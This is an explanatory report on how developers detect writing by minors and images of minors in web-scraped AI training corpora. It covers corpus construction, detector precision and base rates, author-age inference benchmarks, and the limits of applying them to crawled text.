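# Finding writing by minors and images of minors in AI training data

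## What is being looked for, and how a detector is judged

AI models learn from very large collections of text and images, called training corpora, which developers gather mostly from the public web. People under 18 wrote some of this material and appear in some of it. Developers and outside researchers look for it with detectors, which mark each document or image in a corpus as a likely hit or not. A detector can be a word list, a statistical classifier or another AI model. What should count as a hit depends on the purpose of the search, which can range from deleting illegal pictures to reporting what a corpus contains. Most of this work defines a minor, or child, as anyone under 18, as does the United Nations.

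### How a web corpus comes together

Most web corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot roughly every month. For text, *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of building an open language model, fully documents how the institute turned these snapshots into training data. The institute began with 104 snapshots holding 252.6 billion documents. It extracted the text from each page, then removed pages from addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that were too short, too long or full of symbols and repetition, and anything not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents, and removing exact and near copies reduced them to 9.7 billion. Software sorted these by topic and quality score, and the institute drew from the resulting bins for its training mix, about 76% of which came from web pages. None of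 the steps for web pages depends on who wrote a page or how old the writer was, and the only date involved is the crawl date, which can be years after the page was written.

An image model needs pictures with descriptions. The best-known open collection is LAION-5B, from the German nonprofit LAION. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues describe how they built it in *LAION-5B* (2022). They searched Common Crawl's pages for images with alt text, the short description a site can attach to a picture for people who use screen readers. They downloaded the pictures and discarded tiny files and very short texts. Then they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image, to filter out weak matches. That step removed about 90% of the candidates and left about 5.85 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption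 19M)* (2025).

No person reviewed the result. Buschek and Thorp calculate in *Models All The Way Down* that looking at each image for one second would take 781 years of full-time work. They also note that site owners often write alt text for search engines, so the caption beside a picture of a child may be a product name.

LAION then discarded the pictures. Its datasets are lists of web addresses with the text found beside each image, which LAION's *Questions, answered* calls "simply indexes to the internet". Anyone who wants the images has to download them again. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) attributes this practice to storage costs (LAION-5B's images come to several hundred terabytes), privacy concerns and copyright. CommonPool, a later collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, has the same form. *A Common Pool of Privacy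 Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a table whose rows hold an address, a caption and metadata such as the image's size.

Anyone searching for children in a dataset distributed as a list of image addresses has to download the images first, and the images available change over time. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, tried in September 2024 to download every training image in CC3M, a Google dataset of 3.3 million image-caption pairs, and got about 68% of them. Two developers who use the same list a year apart therefore train on different pictures. Distributing addresses does help privacy, because a person who takes a photo offline also removes it from every later download, though not from copies people already hold. Kireev and colleagues released their own dataset as addresses for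 this reason.

### By minors, showing minors, about minors, for minors

A document or picture can involve children in four ways, and a detector for one may be useless for another. Content *by* minors, or minor-authored content, is anything a person produced while under 18. Content *showing* minors is any picture with a person under 18 in it. Content *about* minors has them as its subject, and content *for* minors is intended for them. The broader term "minor-depicting content" covers pictures that show a person under 18 and text that describes one, so it includes a case history of a 12-year-old patient but not a table of school attendance figures.

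| Example | By | Showing | About | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 16-year-old's report on a local election in the school newspaper | yes | no | no | yes |
| A parent's blog post with a photo of a sixth birthday | no | yes | yes | no |
| An adult's memoir of being 14 | no | no | yes | no |
| A cartoon child in an adult artist's picture book | no | only if drawings count | a fictional one | yes |
| An adult's web page explaining volcanoes to eight-year-olds | no | no | no | yes |
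| A 15-year-old's selfie, with a caption about her weekend | yes | yes | yes | no |

A text's subject doesn't reliably show whether a minor wrote it. An adult wrote the memoir, though it is full of classrooms and parents, and the election report may read like any other local journalism even though a minor wrote it.

For pictures, Hong and colleagues distinguish the data subject, whom the data concerns, from the data owner, who typically created the image, and the uploader, who put it online. In the birthday photo, the child is the subject and the parent is probably both the owner and the uploader. A rule about the age of account holders therefore screens for content by minors but does very little about content showing them.

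Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts shows that excluding minors' accounts does not exclude images of minors. Evans (2024) reported in *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts* that Meta's global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, told an Australian inquiry that the company did not scrape the accounts of people under 18. When a senator asked about public photos of his children on his own account, she acknowledged that Meta would scrape those. In Germany, the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected an application to stop Meta's training on adults' public posts because the applicant had waited too long, but it thought it obvious that such training would also process children's personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, explained in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that a user's objection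 does not cover photos of that user on someone else's account.

### Actual and apparent age

An image alone can show only apparent age, meaning how old a person looks. Establishing actual age requires outside evidence, such as a birth date and the date of the photo. Kireev and colleagues used only apparent age to label their benchmark of 10,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M. Two of them looked at every image and labelled it "Child" if they thought it more likely than not that someone in it was under 18. They ruled out searching for the person's real identity because many jurisdictions include apparent age in the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, and because apparent age can also be judged in drawings and statues, which have no actual age.

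The two annotators settled most of their disagreements by discussion and failed to agree on only 63 images. Their score on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was about 0.98. This is good evidence that two people see the same age in the same picture, but not that they are right about the person's actual age. Because the benchmark uses apparent age, it would count a 19-year-old who looks 16 as a child and miss a 17-year-old who looks 22.

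A check of an account holder's current age misses writing and images from when that person was a minor. Suppose a 40-year-old woman posts a photo of herself at six, and a 31-year-old man still has posts online that he wrote at 15. The photo shows a child under either meaning of age, and the posts count as written by a minor because authorship is judged by age at the time of writing.

Meta told European users in April 2025 that it uses posts and comments from accounts whose owners are at least 18, including everything they had made public since creating the account. On that wording, when someone who joined at 15 turns 18, Meta also uses their public posts from the previous three years. Claybaugh, asked about such users in 2024, could not say whether the company took their earlier data. A platform could in principle compare the date of each post with the owner's stated date of birth, but a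 developer working from Common Crawl will seldom have either date.

### Why anyone looks

The narrowest target is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries. The United States legal definition requires both sexually explicit conduct and a person under 18, so it excludes an ordinary birthday photo. Countries differ on drawings and other fictional depictions. A developer who wants only to remove illegal material does not need to find every child in the corpus. When LAION (2024) reissued its dataset as Re-LAION-5B, for example, it used lists of known links and image hashes supplied by partner organisations.

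A detector meant to protect privacy has a different target, real children who could be identified. France's data protection regulator, CNIL, wrote in *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026) that web scraping poses more serious risks when the data concern minors. *Neglected Risks* (Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes an image filter designed for this purpose. The strictest version of its instructions tells the model to disregard cartoons and any child whose face is not visible, on the grounds that nobody could track or profile a child from such a picture. Text can also identify a child, for example when a caption includes a name. A cruder measure is to exclude whole sites, which requires no judgement of anyone's age. According to Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France*, CNIL recommends that developers who cannot set precise collection criteria in advance exclude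 certain kinds of site, such as social networks with mostly underage users.

A developer may also want to limit what an image model can produce. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, explain that deleting CSAM is not enough for this, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may be able to combine the two. Child filtering, which removes images of children before training, is meant to keep the model from learning one of the two. The filter has to cover any depiction of a human under 18, including paintings, digital art and partly visible bodies, because a model could learn the shape of a child's body even from a sculpture.

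Creţu and colleagues would therefore flag a photograph of a child walking away from the camera, while Caetano and colleagues would keep it. The 40-year-old's childhood photo also matters more for one purpose than the other. A model can learn from it what a six-year-old looks like, whoever posted it, but the privacy objection is weaker because the person in it chose as an adult to publish it.

Finally, some people only want to document a corpus. CommonPool's curators, for example, wrote in its datasheet that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". Quantifying such a statement requires an estimate of prevalence, the share of the corpus that consists of target items. This can be estimated from a random sample without classifying every item. Kireev and colleagues used an object-detection program to remove CC3M images without people, which left 42% of the dataset. In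 a hand-labelled sample of the remaining images, 16.9% showed a child. That implies about 7% of the whole dataset, provided the program overlooked few people.

### Detection rate, false positives and precision

Let *p* be the prevalence. The detection rate *d*, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of target items that the detector flags. The false positive rate *f* is the share of all other items that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are targets. In a corpus of *N* items the detector correctly flags *d* × *p* × *N* of them and wrongly flags *f* × (1 − *p*) × *N*. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags, *N* cancels:

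precision = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Creţu and colleagues tested detection methods on the CC3M benchmark, where 16.9% of the images show children. The method with the highest detection rate found 93.9% of those images and wrongly flagged 35.0% of the rest. Out of 10,000 such images, 1,690 would show a child, and the detector would flag 1,587 of them along with 2,909 of the 8,310 others. Its precision is 1,587 divided by 4,496, or 35.3% (the published figure is 35.2%; the difference is due to rounding), which means almost two thirds of the images it flags contain no child.

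That precision does not carry over to another corpus. At the 7% prevalence of CC3M as a whole, the same two rates would give a precision of about 17%, and the detector would flag about 39% of the images. It actually flagged 27.2%. If the detection rate held up, the false positive rate on the full dataset must have been closer to 22% and the precision about 24%. A lower false positive rate is plausible because the benchmark contains only images in which the program had found people, and a child detector is more likely to wrongly flag a photo of a young adult than a photo of a landscape. The false positive rate depends on what the other items are, so a rate measured on one dataset gives only a guess at the rate on another.

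High precision is hard to achieve when targets are rare. If one item in a thousand is a target, and a detector finds 90% of the targets but wrongly flags 1% of everything else, only about 8% of the items it flags are targets.

How much each error matters depends on why someone is looking. A developer trying to limit an image model cares most about misses, and Creţu and colleagues estimate that their filter left at least 9,800 images of children in CC3M. False positives remove usable training data, and where people have to check each flagged item, low precision means they spend much of their time on false alarms. Someone documenting a corpus can tolerate both kinds of error if the rates are known, because the true prevalence equals (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). Without that correction, the flagged share can be far from the true prevalence. In the worked example, the detector flags 45%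 of the images, while 16.9% show a child.

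## Inferring a writer's age from text

Few web pages give their writer's date of birth, so a developer looking for text by minors usually has to infer age from the words on the page. Researchers have worked on this problem, called author-age inference, since the mid-2000s, at first to study how language changes with age and later, among other things, to catch adults posing as teenagers on social networks. Very little of this work was designed to tell whether a writer was under 18, which is what a developer screening training data needs to know, so the published scores are easy to misread.

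### Stated age, life stage and style

The most direct evidence is a statement of age, such as "I'm 15". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to identify Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. The instructions to the model ranked a stated age as strong evidence; references to school, parents, exams and timetables as supporting evidence; and slang, emotional tone and internet culture as weak evidence.

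A stated age has an advantage over an account profile because it dates from the time of writing. Someone who truthfully wrote "I'm 15" in 2009 was 15 then, regardless of when a crawler collected the text. But people lie about their age, and the sentence may be dialogue in a story or a quotation from another user. Phrases like "when I was 15" also contain an age but usually come from adults.

Life-stage clues are details of daily life that are typical of an age. A curfew, a chemistry test or a phone confiscated by a parent suggests a minor, while rent, night shifts or a mortgage suggests an adult. It can be hard to tell whose life a clue describes. A mother may write about her son's exams, and a 35-year-old accountant may be revising for exams of her own. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that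 judges whether the speaker in a dialogue is under 18. The system has to attach each clue to the current speaker, and it disregards school memories, quoted material and remarks about other people. It counts weak clues, such as family conflict or a childish tone, only when several of them agree and no stronger clue contradicts them.

Correctly identifying a writer's life stage still leaves some errors around the legal boundary of 18, because many 18-year-olds are still at school and some 17-year-olds are at university.

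Style is how a person writes, including their vocabulary, spelling, grammar and sentence length. *Predicting Age and Gender in Online Social Networks* (Peersman, Daelemans and Van Vaerenbergh, 2011) reviewed early findings on style and age, most of them from blogs. As writers get older, they use pronouns and words of agreement or denial less often, and prepositions and determiners (words like "the" and "this") more often. Teenage bloggers used more words not found in dictionaries. Average sentence length did not correlate with age.

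These are averages over thousands of writers, and some of them depend on birth year more than on age. Peersman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Rosenthal and McKeown could tell, with about 82% accuracy, whether a blogger belonged to the generation before or after social media. An abbreviation typical of 15-year-olds in 2004 may be typical of 37-year-olds now, and a web corpus contains pages from both years. Chat language changes so quickly that Peersman and colleagues expected to have to retrain their classifier constantly. Some researchers who screen posts for teenage writers no longer use style as evidence. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) instructed its model to ignore slang and informal language and to accept a post only on strong clues, such as a stated age.

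### Turning clues into a score

The older systems were mostly statistical classifiers that worked on word counts or on the mere presence of words. A developer trains one on texts by writers of known age. Training gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in minors' texts and negative if it is more common in adults'. The score of a new text is then a sum:

*s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

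Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the text contains word *i* and 0 otherwise, *w*ᵢ is the weight of that word, and *b* is a constant. Logistic regression, a common version of this method, uses the formula 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)) to convert the score *s* into an estimated probability that a minor wrote the text.

In an invented example, the weights are 0.9 for "homework", 1.2 for "mum" and −2.0 for "mortgage", and the constant is −1.5. A post that mentions homework and mum scores 0.6, which converts to a 65% probability that the writer is a minor. A post that mentions homework and a mortgage scores −2.6, or 7%. The developer chooses a threshold and flags every post above it. A lower threshold catches more minors but wrongly flags more adults.

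The 65% is valid only if minors are as common in the collection being searched as they were in the classifier's training data. If minors wrote half of the training texts but only 1% of the collection, the odds of 1.82 to 1 shrink by a factor of 99, and the probability that a minor wrote this post drops to about 2%. Most of the benchmarks below contain roughly equal numbers of younger and older writers, which is unlikely to be true of any web corpus.

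A language model needs no separate training to estimate a writer's age. The developer gives it the text with written instructions, and it returns a label, often with a list of clues and a confidence figure. Because it processes whole sentences, it can in principle distinguish a pupil writing about an exam from a mother writing about her child's exam, which a list of word weights does badly. The model generates the confidence figure as text, so the figure may not match how often the labels are correct, and the developer has to test this before setting a threshold on it.

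### Blogs, chat and the missing ages

The best-known dataset in this field is *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, which Schler, Koppel and colleagues released alongside a 2006 paper on age and gender in blogging. It has 19,320 blogs in three age bands: 8,240 by writers aged 13 to 17, 8,086 by writers aged 23 to 27, and 2,994 by writers aged 33 to 47. Schler and colleagues trained a classifier that put about 75% of bloggers in the right band and separated the teenagers from the oldest band with more than 96% accuracy.

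*PersonalBench* (2026), a test of how well language models imitate individual writers, still draws on the corpus and dates the corpus's posts to between 1999 and 2004. Schler and colleagues recorded a single age for each blogger when they collected the blogs in 2004, so the teenagers in the corpus are now roughly 35 to 40 years old.

Nobody in the dataset is between 18 and 22. This gap makes the age bands much easier to separate, because the classifier never has to distinguish school leavers from first-year students, who are common on the web. The 96% figure is for bands sixteen years apart, so it is almost no guide to how well a classifier can distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

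Peersman and colleagues' own experiment shows how much such gaps are worth. They obtained 1.5 million posts in Flemish Dutch from Netlog, a Belgian social network, along with the ages in users' profiles, which nobody had verified. The posts were very short, averaging 12 words, emoticons and punctuation marks. A support vector machine, another kind of classifier that can weight words in this way, had to separate posts by 11- to 15-year-olds from posts by an older group, with 10,000 posts on each side. Peersman and colleagues kept the younger group the same and changed only the older one:

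| Older group | Ages left out | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and over | none | 71.3% |
| 18 and over | 16–17 | 80.8% |
| 25 and over | 16–24 | 88.2% |

Peersman and colleagues ran three comparisons between younger and older writers. With no age gap between the two groups, the error rate was 28.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out nine years of age between the groups cut it to 11.8% without any improvement in the method. The comparison with no gap is closest to a real corpus, but it divides writers at 16, because the researchers were looking for adults who pose as adolescents and 16 is the Belgian age of consent. None of the three comparisons tests whether the method can separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

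Scores for chat can be much higher. Peersman and colleagues report that Tam and Martell reached an F1 of 0.996 in 2009 when separating teenagers from adults. F1 combines precision (*P*) and detection rate (*R*) into one number, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. Tam and Martell used only 465 teenage and 1,263 adult documents, so their result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a corpus of billions of pages.

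Estimating age in years avoids having to choose age bands. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2011 for blogs, telephone conversations and forum posts, and their estimates were off by 4.1 to 6.8 years on average, depending on the data. An error of four years is small when the writers range from 15 to 70, but it can put a 16-year-old's age at 20. In 2013 Nguyen's group studied Dutch tweets. Their program estimated users' ages more accurately than human readers did, and most of the change in language with age occurred among the young, which is mildly encouraging for finding minors.

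The yearly PAN contests, in which teams compete to infer facts about authors from their texts, have been the main source of labelled data for this kind of work, but their age bands limit their use for finding minors. In 2013 the organisers used the same three bands as the blog corpus, with the same gaps. From 2014 the youngest band was 18 to 24, so systems in the later contests never had to recognise a minor.

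### Language models that infer age

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine language models could infer eight attributes of a writer, including age, income and location, from 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. The best accuracy across all attributes was about 85% for the model's first guess and 95% for its top three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. The models could often still infer age after commercial tools had removed personal details from the comments, so deleting stated ages from a text does not reliably hide the writer's age.

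Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with human readers, because the Reddit users had not supplied their ages. Staab and colleagues labelled the profiles themselves, with the help of forum names and sometimes a search engine. They recorded an age for only 149 of the 520 profiles, although they had restricted the comments to forums likely to contain personal details. The models' accuracy was therefore measured only on writers whose age a careful reader could work out, from about 11 comments each on average. A single web page by an unknown writer will often contain fewer clues than a profile.

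Namvarpour and colleagues' Reddit screen comes closer to a detector for minors, because it directly classifies whether a writer is aged 13 to 17. On 1,000 evaluation posts, it had a precision of 95.4% and a detection rate of 74.0%. Their other figures imply a false positive rate of about 1.6% and that teenagers wrote about 31% of the posts. These results are good, and they fit the screen's instructions to give most weight to stated ages, because few adults claim to be 15 but many teenagers never mention their age.

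The same figures imply that the screen flagged about 24% of the evaluation posts, but in actual use it flagged 6,511 of 9,884 candidate posts, or 66%. Either the evaluation posts differed a good deal from the candidate posts, or the screen's error rates changed between the two, so the 95.4% is only a rough guide to the precision of the final collection. Namvarpour and colleagues did not verify anyone's age, and they describe the posts they kept as "teen relevant" rather than as written by teenagers.

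### Dialogues without a stated age

Zhang and colleagues removed the easiest evidence of age from their test. They built 8,328 synthetic dialogues in Chinese, of which 4,338 were based on anonymised requests for psychological help and 3,990 on topics from 24 school textbooks and 15 adult courses and examinations. They deliberately made the adult speakers easy to mistake for minors. Some are young adults whose worries resemble a teenager's, and others are studying for university or professional exams.

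All 6,663 dialogues for training and validation contain an explicit sign of the speaker's life stage. The 1,665 test dialogues, 833 with minors and 832 with adults, contain no direct statement of age or life stage and come from different families of scenarios. A system that had only learned to spot stated ages would fail on them.

The system combines Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that Zhang and colleagues left unchanged, with a layer of instructions and software they call a harness. The harness retrieves up to three similar training dialogues for comparison and notes clues about time, such as school timetables and work shifts. It also requires every piece of direct evidence to match a passage in the dialogue. The system outputs a confidence score and a label of minor or adult, which defaults to adult if the evidence is insufficient.

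A second model, DeepSeek-V3, proposed changes to the harness based on the system's mistakes on the validation dialogues. A program accepted a change only if it improved at least one measure without lowering F1 or violating any of several other requirements. It accepted 11 of 25 proposals.

Zhang and colleagues compared the result with the same Gemini model given careful direct instructions, and with two smaller models they trained on the task. Their main measure, average precision, reflects how well the confidence scores rank the dialogues. It is calculated by going down the list from the highest score and averaging the precision at each point where another minor appears. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5 on this test. The false positive rates in the last column are derived from the published precision and detection rates.

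| System | Average precision | F1 | Precision | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese RoBERTa, trained on the task | 0.815 | 0.654 | 67.4% | 63.6% | about 31% |
| Aegis-Guard, trained on the task | 0.842 | 0.664 | 89.6% | 52.8% | about 6% |
| Aegis-Guard with harness | 0.874 | 0.785 | 85.4% | 72.7% | about 12% |
| Gemini, direct instructions | 0.882 | 0.856 | 83.2% | 88.2% | about 18% |
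| Gemini with harness | 0.957 | 0.920 | 93.6% | 90.4% | about 6% |

The harness raised Gemini's average precision by 7.60 percentage points and its F1 by 6.37. Most of the gain came from wrongly flagging about a third as many adults as Gemini did alone, while the detection rate rose by only two points. When Zhang and colleagues removed the retrieved dialogues and the clues about time, precision fell to 86.7% and the detection rate rose slightly, so this context mainly stops the system from mistaking adults for minors. When they dropped the rule that evidence must match a passage, precision barely changed, but the detection rate fell to 86.1%.

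Fifty adults aged 20 to 30 also judged 40 of the test dialogues, weighted towards difficult ones. They were right 72.6% of the time on average. They scored 83.4% on the easy dialogues and 54.8%, barely better than chance, on the five borderline ones. Their agreement was 0.405 on Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. The two people who labelled children in photographs for Kireev and colleagues had a Cohen's kappa of 0.98, which suggests that age is much harder to judge from text than from a face.

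The full system did no better than these readers. It was right on 92% of the whole test set, but in three separate runs on the 40 dialogues it scored 60.0%, 77.5% and 65.0%, an average of 67.5%. A majority vote of the 50 readers was correct on 33 of the 38 dialogues that did not end in a tie. These comparisons are rough because there are so few dialogues, but the drop from 92% suggests that the system's overall score depends heavily on the easier cases.

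A larger limitation is that no minor wrote any of the benchmark's dialogues. Each speaker's age label comes from the material and rules used to generate the synthetic dialogue, so the test measures how well one program recovers the age that another was supposed to portray. Real 16-year-olds may leave fewer clues, or different ones. Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to these controlled conditions and say that the output alone should not trigger high-stakes automated decisions.

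They also treat deciding when to judge someone's age as a separate problem. In another test, with 480 requests, the system had to recognise which ones called for an age judgement. Revising its instructions raised the share of these it caught from 71.5% to 86.1%, while precision stayed at about 82%. In their design, a mention of school alone does not justify profiling the speaker. Someone screening a training corpus for minors' writing cannot be this selective, because they have to assess the writer's age in every document.

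### Three exam answers

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, studied real writing by people of recorded age, but only three samples. Three students had handwritten answers to an extra-credit question about happiness in a community-college biology exam. The 17-year-old's answer is formal and cautious, the 28-year-old writes about feeling at home and having what she needs, and the 45-year-old jokes about hockey tickets. Lee studied these answers because the youngest student's writing sounds older than the oldest student's.

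Six models each had to match the three answers to three labels (male, 17; female, 28; male, 45) and state their confidence. Random matching would be right a third of the time. In a separate condition, Lee gave the models no labels and asked for an age estimate. An estimate for the 17-year-old counted as correct if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17.

| Model | Correct matches | Mean stated confidence | 17-year-old's answer matched to an adult | 17-year-old's age correct with no options |
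|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 94% | 67% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 76% | 87% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 35% | 73% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, from 2024) | 25% | 86% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 23% | 88% | 90% | 0% |

The least accurate model was one of the two with the highest stated confidence. Confidence was also a poor guide to which of a model's own answers were right. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. If a developer used any of those three models on these texts, accepting the confident labels and sending the doubtful ones to human reviewers, the reviewers would tend to see correct labels while errors were accepted unchecked.

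Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to estimate ages without a list of options. Claude Fable 5 had labeled the teenager's answer correctly in 92% of its sessions, but its open estimates were correct only 26% of the time, and three models were never correct. Lee takes this to mean that the matching scores partly reflect an ability to rule out the other two people. The scoring was also too lenient for screening out minors, since an estimate of 20 counted as correct even though it would classify the writer as an adult. A developer screening a scraped page would have no list of three candidates and would probably just ask whether the writer is under 18. Lee did not test that question, which may be easier than an open estimate.

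Context also changed the results. When Lee truthfully said that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5 dropped from 94% to 69%, perhaps because the model treated "college" as information about the writers' ages. A neutral description of the source had no such effect on it. Web pages are full of similar context in their addresses, headings and menus. Adding a sentence about how people adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 63% to 84% but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

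Lee's experiment used three texts on one topic in one language, so it cannot show how often models misjudge teenagers. Its 1,081 sessions make the figures fairly precise for those three answers only, and Lee says the numbers are not base rates. Lee also did not compare the results with those of human readers, who might do just as badly on answers whose style is so misleading. The experiment does show that a formal style can lead a current model to take a 17-year-old for an adult with high confidence. Minors who publish online often write formally for a teacher or an editor, as in the school-newspaper report on a local election, so a detector that relied on style would tend to miss the minors who write most like adults.

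Younger children are not necessarily easier to recognise from words alone. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested models on classroom speech by children aged roughly 8 to 11. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Audio Preview each classified more than half of the children as over 13 when given transcripts. Their error rates on the recordings were 11.6% and 2.5% respectively. Shortening the transcripts from 30 seconds of speech to 6 raised Gemini's average estimate from 11.3 years to 16.2.

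### Why ChatGPT's age prediction does not carry over

OpenAI estimates the ages of ChatGPT's users mostly from information about their accounts rather than their writing. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the owner's stated age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. If the system judges that an account may belong to someone under 18, OpenAI moves it to a more restricted version, ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rolling this version out to every under-18 user it could detect.

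Hardly any of these signals exist for a scraped page. A crawl stores the page's content, its address and the date of the visit. It doesn't record when the writer signed up, how often they log in or what time of day they are active. The writer's other posts may be on other sites under other names. Topic is the only signal on OpenAI's list that a page reliably provides, and teachers and parents also write about topics such as homework.

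OpenAI also estimates the account holder's current age, whereas a corpus screen needs the age at the time of writing. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it applies the teen protections, and an adult misclassified this way can verify their age with a selfie or an identity document. A corpus filter's mistakes can't be corrected this way, because a blogger whose posts were removed from a training corpus will probably never find out.

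OpenAI gives no error rate in either of these descriptions, and its help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect". The only public error rate comes from a Wall Street Journal report. According to Sherwood News, the report said the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which would mean a detection rate of about 88%. The Decoder repeats the figure and puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week. If the error rate applied to all of them, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults. The Journal's report described the system as it was around the start of 2026, and OpenAI says it has kept refining the system.

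No matching figure is available for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teen version but gave no rate, and without one nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the system's precision. The rate could be high by design, since OpenAI places users in the teen version when their age is in doubt. A corpus filter with the same policy would discard the writing of every adult whose age was in doubt.

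## Applying age inference to a web text corpus

Texts in benchmarks for author-age inference usually have a single writer and an age label, but web pages seldom have both. A developer who wants to find minors' writing in a crawl can select sites where many writers are minors, search for sentences that state an age, or run a classifier over every document. Only the classifier can cover most of the corpus, but it also produces by far the most false positives.

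### What a benchmark leaves out

One page of a student newspaper may contain an article by a 16-year-old, a quotation from the head teacher, a teacher's edits and comments from parents. A classifier that gives the whole page one score mixes their writing together. Other pages have no individual author whose age could be inferred. A company's product page, for example, may have had five writers. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites from Common Crawl and classified about three quarters of the sites as belonging to organisations.

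Dates are another difficulty, even for researchers with better records than a crawl provides. In *Reviews Matter*, Frens, Davis and colleagues (2018) studied how writers' vocabulary develops on Fanfiction.net, where fans publish stories about characters from existing books, films and games. They needed each writer's age when each chapter was published, so they adjusted the age in the writer's profile by the time between the profile's last update and the chapter's publication. For example, if a profile last updated in January 2012 gives an age of 17, the writer was about 14 when she published a chapter in January 2009. The site did not show dates for individual chapters, so they dated later chapters by the first reader review. A crawled page usually lacks a dated profile, and often lacks a publication date too.

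Most languages also lack texts by writers of known age to train a classifier on. Even for French, *FRENCH-YMCA* (2026) lists only four earlier projects that built collections designed for children. One of them, the French part of the CHILDES archive, consists mainly of dialogues with very young children, who are unlikely to publish web pages.

The hardest problem is that nobody knows the true ages of a crawl's writers, so a developer can't measure a classifier's errors there directly, and test scores are a poor substitute. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, trained classifiers at Google to recognise up to 1,629 languages, and the largest had an average F1 of 90.4% on held-out test data. But when they used such classifiers to collect text from the web, human checks found that for many of the less common languages, only around 5% of the text was in the right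 language. Half of the text labelled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, consisted of English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times. The classifier worked on short sequences of letters, and several of those in "essay" are very common in Oromo.

An age classifier could go wrong in a similar way, for example by flagging text from companies that sell essays to students, and its errors would be harder to find. Caswell and colleagues could find theirs because a reader can see that an English sentence is not Oromo, and a better model raised the median precision of their collections from 5.5% to 71.2%. A reader cannot tell from a page whether its writer was 17 or 19. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, human readers did barely better than chance on borderline dialogues.

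### Choosing documents by source

A developer can compare each document's URL with a list of sites where minors write, then exclude the matching documents or sample them for study. This takes very little computing, less than any other method, and doesn't require estimating the age of individual writers.

Student newspapers suit this method well. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues downloaded 1.95 million articles from the newspapers of 2,483 American schools, all of which used the same website template. They kept high-school articles from 2010 to 2019 and dropped schools with fewer than 100 articles, which left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools across every state. Most of the writers must have been under 18, though some final-year students are 18. The researchers also expect that teachers shaped some of the articles. The collection is not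 representative even of school newspapers, because it omits those that used another template or were not online.

A school's main website is a much worse place to look for children's writing, since staff write most of it. Sites aimed at children have the same problem. Hong and colleagues searched the image-text dataset CommonPool for samples from child-directed websites, but cautioned that these samples are not necessarily children's information. They also could not tell from scraped data whether information had come from a child or was about one.

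Fan fiction is a harder case because many minors and many adults publish on the same sites. Frens and colleagues downloaded about 61.5 billion words of stories from Fanfiction.net. Only 284,448 of its roughly 8.5 million user profiles, or 3.3%, stated an age, and 62.3% of the stated ages were between 13 and 19. The researchers concluded that most users are adolescents. This is uncertain because teenagers may be more willing than adults to state their age, and the range includes 18- and 19-year-olds, who are not minors. Excluding the whole site would therefore remove a lot of writing by minors and an unknown amount by adults.

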